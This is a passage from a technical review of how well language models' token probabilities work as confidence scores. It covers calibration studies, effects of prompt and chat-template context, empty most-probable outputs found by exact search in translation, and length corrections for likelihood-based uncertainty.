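Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) got much better results in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which tested four base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a question, options labelled (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the word "Answer:". The researchers compared the probabilities of the labels. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on BIG-Bench (a large and varied collection of tests), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and LogiQA (logic questions that are hard for language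 models). Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples.

Showing the answer options matters because different wordings of the same answer then don't compete for probability. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, yet Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration there too. The visible options may explain the difference, since choosing between the true answer and the popular mistake is easier than producing an answer without options.

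Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and twenty solved examples did not help. A model can choose among concrete options by comparing them, but to decide on "none of the above" it has to judge whether each option is right in itself, which is closer to what people want from a confidence score.

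The models did better when the researchers showed them one proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated on these questions, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. It had more trouble judging answers it had written itself. Without solved examples, it was poorly calibrated and gave "True" a probability near 50% for most of them. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC.

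Calibration figures from different tests are hard to compare, partly because some researchers count only the probability of the option the model chose, while others count the probability of every option. Suppose a model always gives one of four answer letters a probability of 0.99, splits the rest evenly among the other three, and is right 70% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.29 if only the chosen letters are counted. If all four are counted, it is 0.145, because the three unchosen letters have smaller errors and make up most of the data. Kadavath and colleagues used every option in their diagrams but only the most likely one in their ECE.

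They also briefly tested a chatbot they had trained from the same base models with human feedback. The chatbot looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations.

### Chat models that rank well and calibrate badly

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) tested 15 chat models in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, the largest study of this kind on chat models. They found that the answer-token probabilities were consistently miscalibrated but still helped predict which answers were right.

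In the 2024 version, which covers 14 models, Plaut and colleagues took up to 6,000 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets and put each question in two ways, without solved examples. They recorded the probability of the letter the model chose, for about 600,000 responses in all. Most models were clearly overconfident. For each model, dataset and phrasing they also computed the AUROC. These are the averages for eight of the models:

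| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 0.76 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67% | 0.60 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 0.86 |

Across the 14 models, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.83, so the more accurate models were generally better at ranking their own answers. However, SOLAR and Mixtral ranked theirs far worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was about as accurate. The average AUROC was only 0.58 on WinoGrande, whose questions require working out whom a word such as "he" refers to, although the models were about as accurate there as on the other datasets.

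The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was only −0.21 and was not statistically significant. Plaut and colleagues infer that better models will rank their answers better but will not be better calibrated. The claim about ranking is well supported, but the claim about calibration rests on 14 data points, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.36. Calibration error may well fall somewhat as accuracy rises, if only because ECE falls automatically when an overconfident model gets more answers right.

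The temperature fix of Kadavath and colleagues suggests why ranking would improve with accuracy while calibration would not. Suppose a model answers two-option questions, and the answers it scores at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 are correct 60%, 80% and 90% of the time. If further training multiplies its logits by 2.5, those scores become 0.73, 0.97 and 0.996. The model is now overconfident at every level, but the order of the scores is unchanged, and dividing the logits by 2.5 restores the original values. On this account, calibration error depends mainly on how much training has scaled up the logits, while AUROC depends on what the model has learned. This explanation fits the results of both studies, but Plaut and colleagues did not test it.

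They did show that the ranking is useful. They gave a model one point for a right answer, none for declining to answer, and minus two for a wrong one. Twenty questions with known answers were enough to choose a confidence threshold below which the model should decline. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per hundred questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. The weakest models gained most, but their gains are weak evidence that the ranking is useful, because a model with a negative score can reach zero by declining every question.

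### Long scientific answers

These chat models date from 2023 and 2024 and answered with a single letter. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to newer models and much longer answers. Its benchmark has 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven datasets of science and mathematics questions. It includes base models, instruct models and reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

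In one of their two experiments, Müller and colleagues used the usual confidence score, the probability of the letter A, B, C or D. Many instruct models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, which the researchers call polarisation. Mistral's instruct models were an exception. Calibration error was higher on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on questions of fact.

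The reasoning models fell into two groups. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral usually settled on one option early in their working, and by the time they wrote the answer letter, its probability was close to 1. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 discussed several options at length. Their letter probabilities stayed spread out, and they were calibrated about as well as base models, or better. The researchers suspect that training methods explain the difference, but the four developers have not disclosed enough about their training for outsiders to check.

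Müller and colleagues distinguish polarisation from ordinary overconfidence. They argue that a polarised score has lost its information about individual answers, so no later adjustment can recover it. This may be too strong, because a calibration plot puts scores of 0.991 and 0.9999 in the same bin. If right answers tend to score 0.9999 and wrong ones 0.991, the AUROC is still high. Müller and colleagues report AUROC values but did not use them to judge the scores. Plaut and colleagues did, and found that the scores still ranked answers usefully in most of their overconfident chat models.

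In the other experiment, instruct and reasoning models wrote full solutions. For the multiple-choice datasets, they reasoned about each option separately and judged whether it was correct, which kept them from just comparing letters. The average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions whose answers are hard to look up.

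Multiplying token probabilities gives a long answer a tiny score whether or not its conclusion is right. For 2,403 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, the product is about 3 in 100 billion. Müller and colleagues found this problem with claim-conditioned probability, a method that tries to count only uncertainty about meaning but still multiplies the results. Asking models afterwards whether their answers were true produced scores that were too high, with many models giving "True" a probability near 1 almost every time. Only agreement among repeated answers was well calibrated.

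### The text before the answer

All these tests read a probability after a particular prompt. If a different prompt would change the result, the test measures the prompt as well as the model. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) investigates how much the prompt matters.

The tests used five instruct models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model answered questions from TriviaQA, SciQ (school science), TruthfulQA and MMLU in its own words, which gave 20 combinations of model and dataset with 734 to 1,155 questions each. The prompt asked for the model's best guess and its stated confidence, meaning the probability from 0 to 1 that the guess was correct. A program then marked each answer right or wrong.

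Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the mark fixed. They changed only the text placed before the answer and computed the answer's length-normalised likelihood again. They did this in three contexts:

- In the bare context, the user's message contains the question and the word "Answer:", and the model's reply begins directly with the answer.
- In the "Answer:" context, the user's message contains only the question, and the reply begins with "Answer:".
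- In the "Guess:" context, the user's message is the original request for a guess and a probability, and the reply begins with "Guess:". This is where the model actually produced the answer.

The same answers had an average likelihood of 0.149 in the bare context and 0.732 in the "Guess:" context. A system that declined to answer whenever the likelihood was below 0.5 would decline at least 70% of the time in the bare context.

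| Confidence score | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, bare context | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Likelihood, "Answer:" context | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Likelihood, "Guess:" context | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The AUROC rose from 0.568, little better than chance, to 0.757, and it rose in all 20 combinations. So the context changes how the scores rank the answers.

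The average ECE hardly changed, although the two contexts produced opposite errors. The average likelihood was below the accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations in the bare context, and above it in all 20 in the "Guess:" context. Which error is worse depends on how often the model is right. An average score of 0.149 is closer than 0.732 to an accuracy of 40%, but 0.732 is closer to an accuracy of 70%. Accordingly, the "Guess:" context had the lower ECE in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those below 50%.

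Published comparisons disagree about whether likelihood or stated confidence is the better measure, and the choice of context could account for some of the disagreement. By AUROC, stated confidence beat likelihood on average in the bare context and lost to it in the "Guess:" context. The winner changed in 8 of the 20 combinations by AUROC and in 8 by ECE, counting only cases where the 95% intervals in both contexts excluded a tie. By ECE, changing the context moved the gap between the two measures by 0.287 on average, about as much as the gap itself, which averaged 0.304 in the bare context.

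Kim and Kang added the parts of the prompt one at a time to find out which one caused the improvement. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the reply made little difference. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, raised the average AUROC from 0.55 to about 0.72. Adding the rest of the confidence prompt raised it to 0.757.

A likely reason is that chat models tend to answer a bare question with a full sentence. A one-word answer is then improbable whether it is right or wrong, so its score mostly reflects how unusual such a short reply is. When the prompt specifies a short guess, the likelihood depends more on which guess it is. Two other results support this explanation. On questions with lettered options, where even the bare prompt specifies a letter-only reply, the AUROC gap moved by 0.043 on average and the winner never changed. The shift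 was also weaker in base models, which don't tend to reply in conversational sentences.

The model also assigned higher likelihoods to answers it had produced in the same context. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers by asking for a short guess without a probability. The original answers, written in the "Guess:" context, scored 0.187 higher on average than the second set in that context, but the two sets differed by only 0.008 in the bare context. So a threshold chosen on a model's own answers may be too strict for answers from another source, such as another model.

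Using a different method to compute ECE changed the gap in ECE between likelihood and stated confidence by at most 0.027. Using a stricter marking rule, which accepted only exact matches, changed this gap by 0.181 in the bare context but only 0.005 in the "Guess:" context. Stricter marking lowers accuracy, which in the bare context brought it closer to the low likelihood scores and further from stated confidence. In the "Guess:" context, both scores were already too high, so lowering accuracy moved it further from both.

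The shift also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the study covers only short English answers from open models that did not reason first. It also scores answers in contexts that did not produce them. A system that generated its answers with the bare prompt would get different ones, often longer, and ranking those by likelihood might score better than 0.568. The experiment shows that one model can assign the same answer very different likelihoods depending on the context, but not how well each prompt would work if it were used both to generate and to score answers.

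### Answers presented as the model's own

In a chat model's input, the text before an answer also identifies who wrote it. Chat programs label each message as the user's or the assistant's, in a fixed layout called a chat template. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested the effect of these labels on six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*.

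The first tests used answer-token probabilities on MMLU. Adding the chat template to an instruct model's prompt raised its expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.027 on average, with little change in accuracy. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, ECE rose from 0.118 to 0.167. A comparison with base models showed that the further training instruct models receive had a much larger effect on ECE than the template did.

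In the main experiment, the researchers showed each model a question with one of its four options as the answer, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. They measured confidence as the probability of the word "true", as a stated percentage, and as a choice from a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

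Confidence was higher when answers were presented as the model's own. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for the verbal scale. GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model, showed the same pattern, with differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, would be expected to have the opposite effect.

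The experiment measures the effect of labelling an answer as the model's own. The researchers put each of the four options into the assistant's message in turn, so in most cases the model had not chosen the answer it appeared to have given. The wording also differed slightly between versions, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other, at least when the researchers asked for a percentage. Kim and Kang found a related but smaller effect without any label. When a model had answered a question wrongly, its stated confidence in its own answer was 0.044 higher than in another model's wrong answer.

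Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence. In their tests this lowered the ECE, by 0.098 on average for the probability of "true". Any method that lowers confidence would produce part of this gain, because the model's confidences were too high overall. Only one option in four is right, so the four confidences for a question should add up to 100%. They totalled 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. Reducing them all equally would lower the ECE without making it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones.

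### Rewording the prompt and the answer

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested smaller changes that keep the meaning the same. They wrote ten versions of an instruction to answer briefly, such as "Answer the question with minimal words", and used them with nine models on four sets of factual questions. The length-normalised likelihood of an answer had an average standard deviation of 0.084 across the ten versions. In one example, GPT-4o correctly named the frog in a children's television series as Kiki, but the likelihood of its answer ranged from 0.80 to 1.00 depending on the instruction.

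This effect is small compared with the jump from 0.149 to 0.732 that Kim and Kang observed. The two results are consistent because all ten instructions were requests for a short answer, and the biggest change in Kim and Kang's experiment came from adding such a request.

Rewording the answer can matter more. Xia and colleagues asked GPT-4o where an egg cell has just come from when fertilisation occurs. The expected answer was the ovary, and the model gave it in several forms:

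| Answer | Correct? | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| "Ovary" | Yes | about 0.80 |
| "Ovary." | Yes | about 0.60 |
| "The ovary." | Yes | 0.44 |
| "Fallopian tube." | No | 0.75 |

Adding a full stop lowered the score by about 0.2, and adding "The" lowered it further. The wrong answer scored higher than two of the three forms of the right one. A threshold of 0.7 would have accepted the wrong answer and rejected "The ovary.", even though length normalisation had corrected for the number of tokens. This is a single question, chosen as an illustration. Over all the tests, answers with the same meaning differed much less in likelihood, with an average standard deviation of 0.027.

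The order of options can shift probabilities too. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric* (2024) uses questions whose correct probabilities are known. If the prompt describes a fair coin, for example, a calibrated model should give heads and tails equal probability. GPT-4o-mini often picked whichever of two options the prompt mentioned first, regardless of their stated chances, and Llama-3.1-8B often picked the second.

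### Good results from a score that ignores the answer

Even a score that does well on both calibration and ranking may not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues show this with a simulation of 100,000 questions, each with ten answers. The questions' difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each answer is right with a probability of 1 minus its question's difficulty. They give all ten answers to a question that probability as their score, whether the answers are right or wrong.

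This simulated score has an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Actual likelihoods in their tests did worse, with an average ECE of 0.280 and an average AUROC of 0.729. But the simulated score only separates easy questions from hard ones, so it can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question. Some of the AUROC in the studies of chat models may also come from separating easy questions from hard ones. A test with only one answer per question can't distinguish a model's confidence in its answer from the general ease of the question.

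A reliability test can also show that a probability was too high or too low, but not why. A score of 0.4 can occur because the model has not learned the fact, because it splits probability among several correct answers, or because the prompt makes a longer reply more likely. Kim and Kang could trace a change in the scores to the preceding text because they altered that text and held the answer fixed. Comparisons between finished models lack this control because the models differ in size, data and training at once. Müller and colleagues call their findings observational for this reason, and propose training models with one stage changed at a time to find out what causes polarisation.

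## Search experiments: the outputs a model rates most probable

Reliability tests examine the answers a model happens to give. Researchers can also search all possible outputs for the one with the highest sequence probability, called the mode. When researchers first found the modes of translation models, about half were empty, which shows that more probable outputs are not always better.

### Greedy choice, beam search and exact search

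No program can score every output one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible 20-token outputs than atoms in the observable universe, so search programs take shortcuts.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it can miss the most probable complete output. Suppose a translation can begin with "The" (probability 0.6) or "A" (0.4). The most probable continuation has a probability of 0.3 after "The" and 0.9 after "A". Greedy decoding chooses "The", so its output has a probability of at most 0.18, while the most probable output starting with "A" has 0.36. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, greedy decoding is still widely used.

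Beam search keeps several partial outputs at once, and the number it keeps is the beam size. At each step it extends all of them with every possible token and keeps the best few. With a beam size of two, it would keep both "The" and "A" and find the better output. Beam search can still miss the mode if the mode's first tokens are so improbable that they drop out of the beam.

Exact search always finds the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, made it feasible for neural machine translation (NMT). Their program first runs beam search to get a complete translation, with a probability of, say, 0.0002. It then explores the other possible translations branch by branch and abandons a branch once its probability drops below 0.0002, because adding tokens can never raise a translation's probability. Whenever it finds a more probable complete translation, it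 raises the threshold to that translation's probability. It also tries the end token first at every point, which often raises the threshold early and lets it skip more branches. When no branches are left, the most probable translation it has found must be the mode.

### Empty translations

Stahlberg and Byrne applied this method to a model that translated 2,169 English news sentences into German. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

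| Search method | Missed the mode | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, consisting only of the end token. This was almost always true for sentences of more than 40 tokens. Greedy decoding and beam search produced usable translations only because they usually failed to find the most probable one. With three other translation models, the most probable translation was empty for 26% to 48% of the sentences, so the problem was not limited to one network design.

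A good translation of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each has a sequence probability of 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.0008. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately, the empty translation scores higher. A 19-token translation with the same probability per token would score about 0.0011, slightly higher than the empty one. As translations get longer, a smaller error in the probability of stopping immediately is enough to make the empty translation the model's most probable output.

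Stahlberg and Byrne then tested whether the problem was limited to the empty string. They repeated the search, requiring each translation to be more than a quarter as long as the source sentence. This made exact search much slower, so they could include only 73% of the sentences. Many of the most probable translations were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source, so the researchers concluded that the model had a general bias towards short outputs.

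When Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU on the 48% of sentences that the program could finish, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search. So the most probable translations of the right length were good. Ranking by length-normalised likelihood also helped, raising the BLEU of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 on the same sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne stress that this is still below 37.0 and that normalisation doesn't repair the model itself. For someone who only needs a usable ranking, though, it closed most of the gap with beam search.

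### Why stopping immediately scores so high

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, looked for the cause. Their training data contained no empty translations, so their models should have learned to give them almost no probability. They trained models between English and German and between Chinese and Japanese, then translated 200 sentences in each direction with a very large beam of 512. Removing suspected causes had these effects on the English-to-German model:

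| Training | Empty translations |
|---|---|
| Standard, with label smoothing | 52.5% |
| No label smoothing | 42.5% |
| No label smoothing, unusual lengths removed (most common 75% kept) | 20.0% |
| No label smoothing, unusual lengths removed (most common 50% kept) | 1.0% |
| Label smoothing, a separate end token for each length | 2.0% |

Label smoothing is a training technique that discourages extreme confidence. It trains the model to give the correct next token a probability slightly below 1, here 0.9, and to spread the remainder over all the other tokens. This lowers the probability of each token in a good translation, and the reductions compound over the length of the translation. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a 20-word translation from German has an average token probability of about 0.67 without smoothing. The whole translation has a probability of 0.00034, compared with 0.00013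 for the empty one. With smoothing, the average drops to 0.60 and the whole translation's probability drops to 0.00004, below the empty one's 0.00008. But smoothing can't be the main cause of empty translations, because many still occurred without it.

The shared end token had a larger effect. All translations end with the same token, so the network must make it very likely at the right position and very unlikely everywhere else, while using the same internal representation for it. Shi and colleagues argue that some probability therefore leaks to positions where the token never appeared in training, including the very beginning. To test this, they created 512 end tokens, one for each length, and stopped a translation only when the token matched its position. Empty translations almost disappeared. They also exempted the new end tokens from label smoothing, but this can hardly explain the whole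 drop, since removing smoothing entirely had done much less. The translations still averaged only 86% of the length of the human ones, so the shared end token explains the empty outputs better than the general bias toward short translations.

The leak was worse when the correct length was hard to predict. In the English-German data, sentences of the same length had translations of widely varying lengths, and removing translations of unusual length made empty outputs rare. Lengths were more predictable between Japanese and Chinese, where at most 3% of translations were empty even with standard training. The language pairs also differ in some other relevant way, because keeping only the most common 75% of lengths made English-German about as predictable as Japanese-Chinese, yet 20% of its translations were still empty, compared with 2%.

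### Tasks with many good answers

A good output can also have a low probability because there are many others like it. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with grammar correction, where most sentences have only a few acceptable corrections. It used the same network design for both tasks and no label smoothing.

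In grammar correction, beam search always found the most probable output once the beam size exceeded 10, and larger beams did not reduce quality. That output had 40% of the total probability on average. In translation, quality peaked at a beam size of 4 and fell sharply with larger beams. Even a list of 1,000 translations rarely held half of the total probability. The bias towards short outputs therefore reduces quality most when the probability is spread over many good outputs.

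Yoshida (2023), in the thesis *Making the Most of your Model*, extended exact search to general language models. The largest were LLaMA-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, and two versions trained further to follow instructions, Alpaca and Guanaco. Yoshida gave each model 1,000 instructions and found the most probable response to each:

| Model | Empty modes | Average probability of an empty response |
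|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (base) | 70.7% | 0.00011 |
| Alpaca | 16.0% | 0.000018 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 0.0000025 |

Training on complete responses made empty modes much rarer but did not eliminate them. The base model's result is the hardest to interpret because the model had not learned to answer instructions, and a web document may really end at that point. All three models are far smaller than the leading chatbots of 2026, so the percentages may not apply to those chatbots.

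Whether a mode was empty depended on more than length. For a request to recite the Declaration of Independence, Alpaca's mode was the first 151 tokens of the text, but for a request to write a brief paragraph about the benefits of attending Arizona State University, it was empty. The recitation is longer but has only one correct beginning, while the paragraph could take countless forms.

Some modes were bad in other ways. For 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's mode was a tag meaning "no output". That tag appeared 28 times in its 52,000 training examples. LLaMA's mode sometimes repeated the instruction. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) reports that larger beams produced more translations in the wrong language. Length normalisation can't fix a response that is the right length but copies the input.

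Yoshida also searched for the most probable translation of each fixed length, up to 12 tokens. For a Chinese headline about bombings at Thai tourist sites, the most probable translation overall was empty, with a probability of 0.00037. The most probable four-token translation was "Four people died", at 0.00010, and the most probable twelve-token one was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at 0.00007. In other randomly selected examples, the most probable translations were nearly always fluent once the required length allowed a full sentence. The models had learned what good translations look like, even though an empty one often scored highest.

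### Bad modes without a bad model

Yoshida shows that even a perfect model can have an empty mode, so an empty mode doesn't prove that a model is faulty. In a version of Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings often used to train translation models, 0.39% of the German texts are paired with an empty English text. A model that matched this data exactly would give the empty translation a probability of 0.0039. If a sentence had more than 256 equally likely good translations, each would be less probable than the empty one.

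Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, calculate how much bad training data it takes for a bad output to become the mode. Suppose the bad examples consist of ten outputs, all equally common. If an input has 20 equally likely good outputs, a bad one becomes the mode only when more than a third of the data is bad. A scientific paper might have 2<sup>100</sup> possible abstracts, in which case one bad example in a trillion is more than enough.

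Empty translations in the training data can't explain the results of Shi and colleagues, who trained on none. Yoshida accepts that a model makes an error when it still gives empty translations probability, but considers the error understandable. Training data often contain translations that are cut off partway, and a model that learns from these that a text may stop early could reasonably generalize to stopping at the first position.

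### The most probable output and typical samples

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, object to judging a model by its most probable output at all, because that output may be very unlike what the model usually produces. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but the probability of that sequence is only about 3 in 10 quadrillion. A real sequence usually has around 70 heads. Each sequence of that kind is less probable than 100 heads, but there are vastly more of them.

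The same can happen with translations. Suppose a sentence has 1,000 good translations with a probability of 0.0008 each, and an empty translation with a probability of 0.001. The empty translation is the mode, but someone who sampled from the model would get a good translation 80% of the time.

To see what their models usually produced, Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples for each sentence from six models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, one for each direction. The samples were about as long as human translations, while beam search outputs were usually shorter. Depending on the model, the empty translation appeared at least once for 3% to 33% of the test sentences, but for those sentences it made up only 1.2 of the 1,000 samples on average. For many sentences all 1,000 samples were different, so no single translation stood out.

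This shows that a model can rate the empty translation most probable without expecting translations to be short. The models are still in error, because a probability near 0.001 is far too high for an output that never occurs in the training data. The error involves too little probability to affect most samples, but it can easily change which output ranks first.

Typical samples are not necessarily good translations, either. In Eikema and Aziz's tests, single samples averaged 22.4 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to human translations, while beam search averaged 28.6. When the researchers took 30 samples per sentence and chose the one most similar to the rest, the average rose to 28.8, about the same as beam search. An occasional empty sample does no harm because it resembles none of the others, so it isn't chosen.

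The mode can even be better than a typical sample. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model trained on 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A typical sample has about ten misspellings, but the most probable story has none, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than misspelled.

### From ranking outputs to confidence

Exact search compares different outputs for the same input, and it shows that sequence probability can rank a useless translation of a sentence above a good one. A system that uses likelihood as confidence usually compares answers to different questions to decide which to trust. A score can be bad at ranking outputs for the same input but good at ranking answers across questions, as the simulated score of Xia and colleagues was.

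Real likelihoods show a milder form of this difference. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) drew 30 responses to each question from nine instruct models, on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning tests. They paired right and wrong responses to the same question. The right response had the higher length-normalised likelihood in 59.0% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The method with the lowest calibration error, in which the model rated its answer as 0 or 1, did worst on these pairs, at 52.2%.

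*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four scores in five reasoning models. Each score was based on how strongly the model favoured its top tokens over the alternatives, averaged over the response. In every model, all four scores were better at identifying which questions the model tended to get right than which responses to a given question were right. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the ranking of responses to the same question was close to chance. These were ordinary sampled responses, so the weakness also appears outside the unusual outputs that exact search finds.

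The search results therefore matter more for confidence when answers are free-form than when they are fixed choices. If a model must choose among the letters A to D, every option is one token long, so none can gain an advantage by being short or empty. With free-form answers, the bias can also distort comparisons between questions if some answers are longer or can be worded in more ways than others. In the translation example, the model would appear to have almost no confidence in either the good output, at 0.0008, or the empty one, at 0.001.

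## Statistical studies of output length

Researchers test whether length also distorts the ranking of ordinary answers to different questions by measuring how scores vary with length across thousands of outputs. The two most common likelihood scores change in opposite directions as outputs get longer.

### Summing and averaging

The summed score, which is the logarithm of the sequence probability, falls as an answer gets longer, even if every token has the same probability. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer has one of 0.12. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the first and reject the second, and a system that sends low-scoring answers to a larger model would send mostly long ones.

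*UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then revise their own. In one case, three agents were asked which advantage multicellular organisms have over single-celled ones, and all three chose the right option. Two explained their choice briefly, and their responses each had a log probability of about −13, which is a probability of about 2 in a million. The third wrote a longer explanation, and its response had a log probability of −43, or about 2 in 10 quintillion. One of the first two then revised its response, giving the same answer at greater length, and its log probability fell from −13 to −41.

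The averaged score, or length-normalised likelihood, removes this penalty but can overcorrect. If a name has a probability of 0.10 and every other token has 0.99, the averaged score is 0.31 with one other token, 0.88 with nineteen and 0.98 with 199, although the name is just as doubtful in all three answers. The sequence probability changes less at first, falling from 0.099 with one other token to 0.083 with nineteen.

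A simple model shows why both scores depend on length. Suppose an output of *n* tokens contains a fixed amount of doubt *a* about its content, and each token adds a small amount *b* because the wording could have been different. Then

$$-\log P(y \mid x) \approx a + b\,n, \qquad -\tfrac{1}{n}\log P(y \mid x) \approx \tfrac{a}{n} + b.$$

The summed uncertainty on the left rises with length, while the averaged uncertainty on the right falls because the uncertainty about the content is spread over more tokens. Dividing by *n* completely removes the effect of length only if *a* is zero, meaning that no part of the output is more uncertain than the rest.

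### Measuring the effect of length

Vashurin and colleagues measured both effects in three base models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. All three translated news from six languages into English, and two also wrote one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and solved the school-level word problems in GSM8K. Using up to 2,000 outputs per dataset, the researchers fitted straight lines that predict uncertainty and output quality from length. They rescaled the values first so that the slopes could be compared.

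These are the average slopes. A positive slope for uncertainty means that longer outputs look less certain, and a positive slope for quality means that they are better:

| Task | Summed uncertainty | Averaged uncertainty | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | +0.42 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Summarisation | +0.10 | −0.28 | +0.09 |
| Arithmetic | +0.37 | about −0.1 | −0.23 |

In all 24 combinations of translation model and dataset, longer outputs looked less certain by the summed score and more certain by the averaged one, although two of the averaged slopes were not statistically significant. In summarisation, averaging reversed the dependence on length and made it stronger.

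Vashurin and colleagues conclude that translation quality is effectively independent of length, since the length of a translation depends mostly on the length of the source sentence. This is fair when the slopes for quality are compared with the slope of the summed score. However, they measured quality with three automatic metrics, and 45 of the 72 resulting slopes differed significantly from zero. The table uses COMET, a neural network that rates translations, and the average slope of the COMET scores is nearly as large as that of the averaged uncertainty. The metrics also disagreed in some cases. For Finnish, scores on one metric clearly rose with length, while COMET scores barely changed. The summed score is therefore clearly biased in translation, but the bias of the averaged score is so small that its size depends on how quality is measured.

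### Correcting for length

Vashurin and colleagues remove the effect of length in up to three steps:

1. Collect outputs for the task and fit a line that predicts the uncertainty *u* of an output *y* from its length |*y*|:

$$\hat{u}(y) = \alpha |y| + \beta.$$

2. For each new output, subtract the predicted uncertainty from the actual one. The difference, called the residual, shows whether the output is more or less uncertain than usual for its length.

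3. If length really affects quality on the task, fit a second line, *q̂*(*y*), that predicts quality from length, and subtract that as well:

$$u^{\text{corrected}}(y) = u(y) - \hat{u}(y) - \hat{q}(y).$$

Suppose the first line predicts an uncertainty of 5 for 10-token translations and 11 for 30-token translations. A 10-token translation with an uncertainty of 6 is then 1 above the prediction, and a 30-token translation with an uncertainty of 9 is 2 below it. The short translation is more certain by raw score, but the long one is more certain by residual.

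The line can have any intercept, so it can fit the pattern *a* + *bn*, which division by *n* cannot. The third step, unlike the first two, needs marked answers. It also requires uncertainty and quality to be on comparable scales, because it subtracts one from the other.

The researchers used the first two steps for translation and all three for the other tasks. They then measured the change in the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which shows how much discarding the least confident outputs improves average quality:

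| Score | Translation (COMET) | Summarisation | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log probability | +0.09 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Averaged log probability | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Average entropy | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.00 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

Average entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Agreement between samples compares the wording of several outputs and uses no probabilities.

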